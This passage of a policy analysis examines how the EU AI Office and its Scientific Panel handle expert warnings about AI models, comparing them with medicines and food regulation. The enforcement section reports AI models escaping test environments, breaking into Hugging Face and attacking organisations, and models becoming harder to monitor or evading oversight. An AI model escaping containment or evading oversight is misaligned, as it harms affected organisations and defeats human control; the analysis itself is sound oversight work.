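The panel can issue a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The alert must identify the provider and give the facts and reasons behind the suspicion.

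Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time without asking the AI Office. The alert needs the support of a simple majority of all 60 members, not just of those who vote, so at least 31 must back it. The panel's rules of procedure must cover voting by silence, which could make it much easier to reach 31 because members who do not object normally count as agreeing.

Suppose 31 panel members concluded that a new model could break into electricity companies' networks. The AI Office would have two weeks from receiving their complete alert to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or seek measures against it. Before doing any of these, it would have to inform the board of member states. The secretariat would then appoint three panel members to advise the Commission. If the AI Office decided to do nothing, it would close the alert.

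The two-week deadline limits how long the AI Office can take to choose a first step, but not how long the model can stay on the market while officials investigate. The AI Office can ask the panel for more information, and under the regulation the alert is incomplete until the panel supplies it. A letter asking the company for documents would also count as a response.

The regulation does not require the AI Office to give reasons when it closes an alert. It does require reasons when the AI Office refuses the panel's request for company documents or a national authority's request for the panel's help. The EU's general duty to give reasons might also apply to closing an alert, but only if that counts as a decision with legal effects, and no court has ruled on that.

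A closed alert could also stay out of public view. The AI Office must report regularly to the board on the panel's requests for documents, but for alerts it has to inform the board only before it takes action. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. The regulation does not list alerts among the documents to publish. Panel members could not easily publicise an alert themselves, because they have signed declarations of confidentiality.

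### Testers that the Commission hires

The AI Office has a small staff to oversee companies that employ thousands. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people worked on AI safety, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can select them through an open call, take them directly from the Scientific Panel or hire them through public procurement. If it chooses a panel member, it must consider whether the evaluation would compromise that person's current work for the panel and, if so, reassign that work.

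When the Commission judges whether a tester is independent, it must consider any owners, managers, staff or resources that the tester shares with an AI company, and the tester's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically excludes a tester. A company may object to the tester assigned to its model, and the Commission may end the appointment if the company's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves the objection.

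The AI Office also buys more general technical help. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9,080,000 tender that the AI Office divided into six lots. Five cover particular dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, harmful manipulation, and wider effects on society. The sixth covers software for running the tests. Contractors hold workshops on how each kind of harm might arise, and they develop ways to test for it.

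One contractor, the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI, announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* that it would test how much AI models could help somebody build such weapons, and would brief the Commission regularly on new models and incidents. It also has a smaller role in the lot on manipulation. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired METR, another nonprofit that tests AI models, to help spot signs that models might evade human oversight.

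These contracts do not mean that the AI Office has begun an evaluation under Article 92. A contractor can spend months designing a test for biological weapons before the AI Office demands access to any model. The contractors also have no right to issue a qualified alert. If FAR.AI found something alarming, it could tell the AI Office, but the AI Office would have no deadline to respond.

The pool of qualified people is small, and the groups overlap. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, also sits on the Scientific Panel. The rules permit this because they require members to be independent of AI providers, not of the Commission's contractors. The secretariat would have to manage the overlap if the panel ever reviewed a test that FAR.AI had designed.

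### Evaluators that companies hire

Companies also bring in their own outside evaluators. Article 55 of the Act requires a company to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its model, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting that duty, specifies when outside evaluators should take part. These evaluators help the company show that it has complied. The AI Office may rely on their results, so it has reason to care whether the evaluators are competent and whether the company could have influenced them.

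On 15 July 2026 the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring such evaluators. It published its conclusions on 21 October, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises them. Evaluators should know the relevant field, such as biology or cybersecurity, have the skills to test models, and be free from the company's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants were broadly positive but asked for clearer criteria, especially on financial independence.

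That criterion is awkward because companies generally choose these evaluators and can decline to hire them again. Scoring could reduce the problem by making it harder to rely on a compliant or unqualified evaluator, but some of the problem would remain. The AI Office presents the report only as its current view, which may change.

| | Scientific Panel | Testers the Commission hires | Evaluators companies hire |
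|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects them | The Commission, after an open call | The Commission | The company whose model they test |
| Who they work for | The AI Office and national authorities | The AI Office | The company |
| Access to models and documents | Documents, if the AI Office agrees; models only if the Commission appoints a member to evaluate one | Whatever the Commission demands from the company for an evaluation | Whatever the company grants |
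| Can issue a qualified alert | Yes, by simple majority | No | No |

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's first cases arose from two incidents shortly before its powers took effect. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

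On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The members discussed the loss of control over models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI that helps build better AI.

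Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. The AI Office had sent them requests for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how the companies monitored the use of their models.

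In November the Commission was pressing both companies for more information. According to a spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Since its October meeting, the Scientific Panel had contributed some of the questions sent to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission does not say which. Its description of the requests closely matches the spokesperson's account in November, so the panel probably had more influence on the later questions than on the first. There is no public sign that 20 members had to authorise a formal request. The AI Office appears simply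 to have accepted the panel's suggestions.

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, almost six months after its appointment. AI Office staff described the first enforcement actions and said where they needed scientific advice. The members then discussed what their initial work should cover in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

No qualified alert or Article 92 evaluation is publicly known. In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies, which rules out a formal evaluation of either company's models in this investigation. An alert could exist without the public knowing, though the Commission's account of the November meeting does not mention one.

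Some critics want the AI Office to move faster. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) recorded complaints in October about the pace and resources of enforcement. In November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the Act relies too heavily on what companies say about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify those claims.

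Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission can open such proceedings without an alert or an evaluation, so the first fine under these rules could come without either.

The companies may have a strong defence, since the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), the latter a member of the Scientific Panel, argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the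 Act, but that companies may not have to report similar incidents in future. If the exemption covers all testing before release, the AI Office would have little power over an unreleased model, even one that had broken into other organisations' computers.

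## What do medicines and food suggest for the AI Office?

In the EU, experts have had the most influence where a company could not sell its product without their opinion, and where the Commission had to decide by a deadline and explain any disagreement. The AI Office's Scientific Panel has none of these advantages in full. A company can release a model before the panel has looked at it, and the AI Office has no stated duty to give reasons when it closes a formal warning from the panel. This suggests that the Commission will find the panel's advice easier to set aside than the EMA's or EFSA's. There is no direct evidence yet, because the panel has not publicly issued a warning.

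### Seven features compared

| | CHMP (medicines) | EFSA (food) | Scientific Panel (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | The law and the company's application | Usually the Commission or a company's application; also governments, Parliament or EFSA itself | Usually the AI Office; members can also start alerts and other tasks themselves |
| Form of the advice | A recommendation to authorise or refuse, with conditions of use | A finding about risk or evidence, sometimes with proposed conditions | An opinion or recommendation on request, or a qualified alert |
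| Publication | A summary within days, the full report after the decision | The full opinion, normally before governments vote | Opinions, except for secrets and strategic interests; no stated duty for alerts |
| Who holds the evidence | The company, which must supply enough to win approval | The company, which must supply enough to win approval | The company; the panel has to ask the AI Office to obtain it |
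| Deadline for the Commission | A decision 67 days after the opinion | A draft two to nine months after the opinion | Two weeks to respond to an alert; none for a restriction |
| Duty to explain a departure | A detailed explanation | An explanation, except in the rules on approving pesticides | None stated for closing an alert |
| Who can go to court | The company and governments; patients rarely | The company and governments; environmental groups in some cases | The company, over a restriction or fine; almost nobody over a closed alert |

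The CHMP has to decide whether each medicine's benefits outweigh its risks, so the Commission cannot keep an awkward subject away from it. The AI Office, by contrast, chooses most of the panel's tasks. The European Commission reported that the Office invited members to suggest topics at their November meeting, though only for discussion with the Office.

The European Commission's regulation on the panel also lets members start alerts and other tasks on their own initiative. If three of them ask for a hearing with outside groups to gather evidence, the chair may have the secretariat organise one, and the hearing's conclusions must be public. A hearing could therefore draw attention to a danger even if a formal alert stayed secret, as long as members revealed nothing confidential.

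The rules on evidence probably matter most. A company that gives the CHMP too little data does not get its licence, so it has a strong reason to supply more. An AI company that supplies too little may face a fine, but it can keep selling its model in the meantime. The panel cannot itself demand the data. Even if the AI Office agrees that the panel needs certain documents, under the regulation it "may" prepare a request for them but does not have to.

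The courts are also less likely to correct the Commission when it wrongly dismisses an alert from the panel than when it wrongly acts against a company. OpenAI could challenge an order to withdraw a model, but a panel member who disagreed with a decision to close an alert would probably face the same obstacle as a patient who objects to a new drug. A government could sue the Commission for failing to act, but it would have to show that the Commission had a duty to act, and the AI Act mostly gives the Commission powers it may choose not to use. These are inferences from the general rules on EU court cases, since nobody has brought such a case.

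### One test result under three sets of rules

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had compromised Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 runs at a median cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

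AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the models for attacks. Of EFSA's four steps, the result is therefore closest to hazard identification, because it established what the model can do but not how likely that is to harm anyone. An exposure assessment would also have to cover how often the safeguards fail, who can get around them and how well real companies defend their networks.

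Suppose an EU tester had obtained this result and the responsible EU body had sent its findings to the Commission or the AI Office on 1 December. The medicines and food versions are hypothetical, since neither medicines law nor food law covers AI models.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Under the medicines rules, it could not have done so then, because it would first have needed an authorisation. A committee would have judged the whole product, including its safeguards and its usefulness, and could have stopped the clock until OpenAI supplied tests with the safeguards on. The committee might have recommended a refusal, or an authorisation that limited the most powerful version to security teams OpenAI had vetted. The Commission would have to decide by 6 February 2027, and would need to explain in detail why it disagreed if it dropped the restriction. It could also return the opinion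 to the committee, as it did with Leqembi, but the model would stay off the market while the committee reconsidered it.

The food rules would leave more of the decision to the Commission. The experts would publish their assessment of the danger, and the Commission would have to put a draft to the governments by 1 March 2027 under the rules for genetically modified food, or by 1 September under those for additives. The Commission could weigh the model's value to people who defend networks, or the cost to European firms of doing without it. If it disputed the test result, it would need scientific evidence of comparable quality, as the court required in *Pfizer*. It might also never decide, as with maize 1507. OpenAI could not sell the model in the EU while it waited for a decision.

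Under the AI Act, the Commission's obligations would depend on who had run the test. The AI Office could ignore a report from one of its contractors. If the Commission had appointed the tester to carry out a formal evaluation, the result might justify requesting that OpenAI reduce the risk, under threat of a fine, but the Commission would not have to make the request.

The Scientific Panel could force the AI Office to respond, but only if at least 31 of its 60 members backed an alert. The Office would then have until 15 December to ask OpenAI for information, evaluate GPT-6.2 Astra, seek measures against it or close the alert. The Office could reasonably ask the panel how the model performs with its safeguards on, and the alert would count as incomplete until the panel answered. The panel might not be able to answer, because OpenAI has most of that information. The model would stay on sale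 throughout this process.

| Rules applied | Is the model on sale in the meantime? | What the Commission or AI Office must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | No | Adopt a decision, or return the opinion | 6 February 2027 |
| Food additives | No | Put a draft to the governments | 1 September 2027 |
| AI Act, after a qualified alert | Yes | Choose a first step, or close the alert | 15 December 2026 |
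| AI Act, after a contractor's report | Yes | Nothing | None |

The AI Act has the shortest deadline in the table, but a request for documents would be enough to meet it. The AI Office might also learn little new from the alert about the model's abilities, since OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cyber rating, "Critical", at launch. It would still be unclear whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough for a model with that rating.

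### Without an approval gate, delay favours the company

An AI company whose model is already on sale can lose money only once the Commission acts, whereas a company waiting to sell a new medicine loses money while the Commission hesitates. Disputes over products already on the market are therefore more relevant to how the AI Office might behave, and disputes over new medicines, such as Orphacol, are a poor guide.

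In 2018 the Commission asked regulators to reconsider their advice to suspend hydroxyethyl starch, and hospitals kept using it for four more years. Many producers have also kept making health claims about plants while the Commission leaves the rules unsettled. These cases suggest that a firm deadline for a final decision would matter more for AI than for medicines, but the AI Act sets a firm deadline only for the first step.

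Under the lower court's *Artegodan* judgment, authorities need new evidence to withdraw a medicine whose benefits the manufacturer has proved. An AI company does not have to prove its model's benefits before release, so it would have a weaker argument that the Commission needs new evidence to take the model off the market. This difference may help the AI Office, although no court has ruled on the point.

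### Models change faster than committees work

A medicine's active ingredient doesn't change during an assessment, but AI companies replace their models within months. According to Constantin, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to compromise Zero Energy, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours. A scientific opinion on GPT-6 Astra would therefore have understated what its successor could do.

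The test became outdated almost as quickly. AISI reported in April that a model had for the first time completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then spent five months building a new test, Zero Energy, and two models beat it on their first attempt. AISI's chief executive said he had expected it to last much longer. If OpenAI had applied for approval on 13 November, when AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra, the standard medicines timetable of 277 days would have run until 17 August 2027.

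Medicines regulators have a milder version of the same problem. DG SANTE acknowledges that it is hard for legislation to keep pace with innovation, and the new medicines law includes several provisions to deal with this. One is an authorisation for a treatment with a fixed part and a variable part that doctors tailor to the patient. Another allows the Commission to authorise a medicine on incomplete data in a public health emergency, while the EMA keeps reviewing new evidence and updating its opinion.

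An AI regulator could assess a family of models that share the same core and have testers revise its opinion with each release. This is an inference from medicines law, and it would work only if the company could define in advance how far a new version may differ from the old one. Such limits are much harder to define for a model's abilities than for a drug's ingredients.

### Evaluators measure different things

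The EMA's scientists publish detailed guidelines on what counts as good evidence. There are no comparable guidelines for testing AI models, and careful evaluators can give quite different impressions of the same model.

The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI found that the model compromised a network with strong security controls in all 11 completed runs. The findings do not necessarily conflict, because the targets differed and neither evaluator used an official definition of "hardened". A Commission official who had read only one of the reports could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

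The choice of measure also matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's test of evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although one of them always solved Zero Energy and the other never did. A regulator who relied on the evasion score would have seen almost no difference between the two models.

Simulated networks also leave out some real defences. AISI said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its test networks had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. Medicines regulators face a similar problem, because patients in clinical trials differ from patients in ordinary care. But they can order further studies once a medicine is on sale. They also have decades of experience of how trial results carry over, while AI evaluators have very little comparable experience.

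The Scientific Panel could help to close this gap. The Future of Life Institute lists developing evaluation methods and benchmarks among the panel's tasks. The history of the EMA suggests that this slow work could eventually give the panel more influence than its alerts, because published standards make it harder for a company or the Commission to dismiss a result. This is again an inference, and it assumes that the standards can keep up with the models.

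### No agreed test, and few companies to apply it to

The CHMP applies a legal test of quality, safety and efficacy. The AI Act has no equivalent test. It does not specify when a model's ability to attack computer networks is too great, or what benefits could justify that ability.

Companies have filled part of the gap themselves. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra under its Preparedness Framework, a set of safety rules first published in December 2023. OpenAI wrote the threshold, tested the model against it and decided which safeguards to apply. AISI's result supported the rating, but AISI checked the model against OpenAI's own definition. This is a little like letting a drug manufacturer decide what counts as a serious side effect, even if outsiders then count the cases.

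It is hard to assess a model's risks without considering its benefits, because, as OpenAI points out, more capable models can strengthen defences as well as enable attacks. The CHMP would weigh benefits and risks against each other, as it weighed slower decline against bleeding in the brain for Leqembi. A qualified alert covers only the risk, and the panel has no instructions for weighing that risk against anything else.

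The AI Office oversees a handful of developers of the most advanced models, and each decision could affect a product with hundreds of millions of users. Companies and their home governments are likely to press harder over such a decision than over a single medicine. The CHMP, by comparison, assesses dozens of products a year from many manufacturers, so it can build up precedents, and no single refusal decides the future of the industry.

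Outsiders will also find it harder to judge whether the AI Office listens to its experts. If the panel issued five alerts a year and the AI Office closed one, it would have departed from the panel's advice 20% of the time, but outsiders could not tell from one case whether it was ignoring good advice or had rightly rejected a weak alert.

### The AI Office is part of the Commission

After BSE, food law separated the scientists from the officials who act on their advice. The AI Office combines the two roles.

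The Commission has also taken important steps before hearing from the panel. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to AI companies on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. On 11 September, according to Cornelißen, a Commission spokesman publicly told the companies to "get their house in order". The panel held its special meeting on the incidents four weeks later. This was quick by the standards of EU regulation, and it would be hard to argue that the AI Office should have waited. But it suggests that the panel's advice will often arrive after officials have formed a view.

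The arrangement also has an advantage, because the AI Office employs people who can evaluate models and could therefore spot a badly designed test or a careless alert. The Commission cannot check the EMA's work, which is partly why it usually defers to the EMA. But the AI Office could also use its expertise to find plausible reasons for rejecting an alert that was merely inconvenient. Which happens more often will depend largely on whether outsiders can read the Office's reasons.

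### Proposals to license AI models

Most published proposals to regulate AI like medicine are modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes two approvals for the largest AI projects, one before a company starts a big training run and another before it releases the model. According to the paper, much work has to happen before such a system could function, so it makes ten recommendations, three of them urgent.

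Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which *Certified Safe* cites, is more doubtful, arguing that a simple copy of drug approval would suit advanced AI badly. This is partly because the product is hard to define, and partly because experts know too little about the possible harms to assign them probabilities. Both points fit the Zero Energy result, which concerned a pre-release version of a model with its safeguards off.

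The FDA also differs from the EMA in that its own staff assess a drug and the agency itself then decides whether to approve it, after consulting outside advisers if it wishes. An AI Office with the power to approve models would be more like the FDA than like either EU agency, and the Scientific Panel would resemble the FDA's advisory committees, whose advice the FDA may reject.

The Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group have asked for something less drastic than licensing. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of 16 November 2026, they call for stronger testing and human oversight before companies deploy AI that is highly autonomous or difficult to withdraw, while lower-risk uses may move faster. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. The campaigners and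 researchers whose letter Uuk summarises asked in November for the capacity to check specific claims, such as how much computing power a company has used and the results of its evaluations.

Better testing would improve the evidence, but the Commission would not be obliged to act on it unless the law gave expert findings more weight.

### The case for giving expert findings more force

In the strictest version, a qualified alert would oblige the Commission to restrict the model until the company had dealt with the risk. Supporters could point out that more than half of the panel must already back an alert, and that panel members are not allowed to work for AI companies. They could add that the Commission will come under heavy pressure not to act against a popular product, much as governments come under pressure to approve a particular drug. A binding rule would protect the Commission from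 that pressure and prevent it from quietly closing an alert.

The best argument against making the panel's vote binding is that an alert only has to state a reasoned suspicion. Under the present rules, most members might vote without having seen the company's documents, and some might support the alert simply by not objecting. The *Meroni* doctrine would probably also be an obstacle, since the panel would be choosing between safety and other aims. A binding vote would also make 60 part-time experts an obvious target for lobbyists. Ossege's work on EFSA suggests that experts may keep their independence more easily when someone else makes the final decision.

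These objections are much weaker against a presumption, under which the Commission would have to follow the experts unless it gave a good reason not to. The new medicines law has a rule roughly like this. If the EMA confirms, after hearing from the company, that a medicine needs a further study, the Commission must make the study a condition of the authorisation unless it returns the opinion to the agency.

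An equivalent for AI could start with evaluations. After an alert, the AI Office would have to evaluate the model unless it published its reasons for declining, with any secrets removed. A mistaken evaluation would use some staff time and inconvenience the company, whereas a mistaken ban could take a useful product away from millions of people, so it makes sense to give the experts more say over whether to investigate than over what to do afterwards. However, the unit that evaluates models is small, and even a few unnecessary evaluations could delay more important ones.

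### The case for keeping the judgement political

How much risk of cyberattack Europeans should accept in exchange for better tools depends on how people value security, economic growth and access to technology, and on who would bear the losses. Tests cannot settle such a question, and the court in *Pfizer* refused to let scientists do so. EU lawmakers let the Commission consider an open list of factors when deciding on food because they took the same view. The argument for political judgement is stronger for AI, because experts are unsure what their tests mean. Politicians are also accountable to voters for bad decisions, at least indirectly, unlike members of the Scientific Panel, whom voters cannot remove.

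Defenders of the experts can accept this and still object that the AI Act does not guarantee that a politician will make the judgement. The Commission has left farmers and Pioneer without a decision on maize 1507 for more than two decades, and the Ombudsman found that it had not clearly explained why it approved several pesticides despite EFSA's concerns. In both cases the Commission had wide discretion, but the public could not easily see how it used that discretion. If the AI Office closes an alert without publishing its reasons, voters cannot hold anyone responsible for the decision.

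A presumption in favour of an evaluation would still leave the political choice to the Commission, but would make that choice harder to avoid. Under such a rule, an alert about the Zero Energy result on 1 December would have given the AI Office two weeks to either start testing GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards on or publish its reasons for not doing so.
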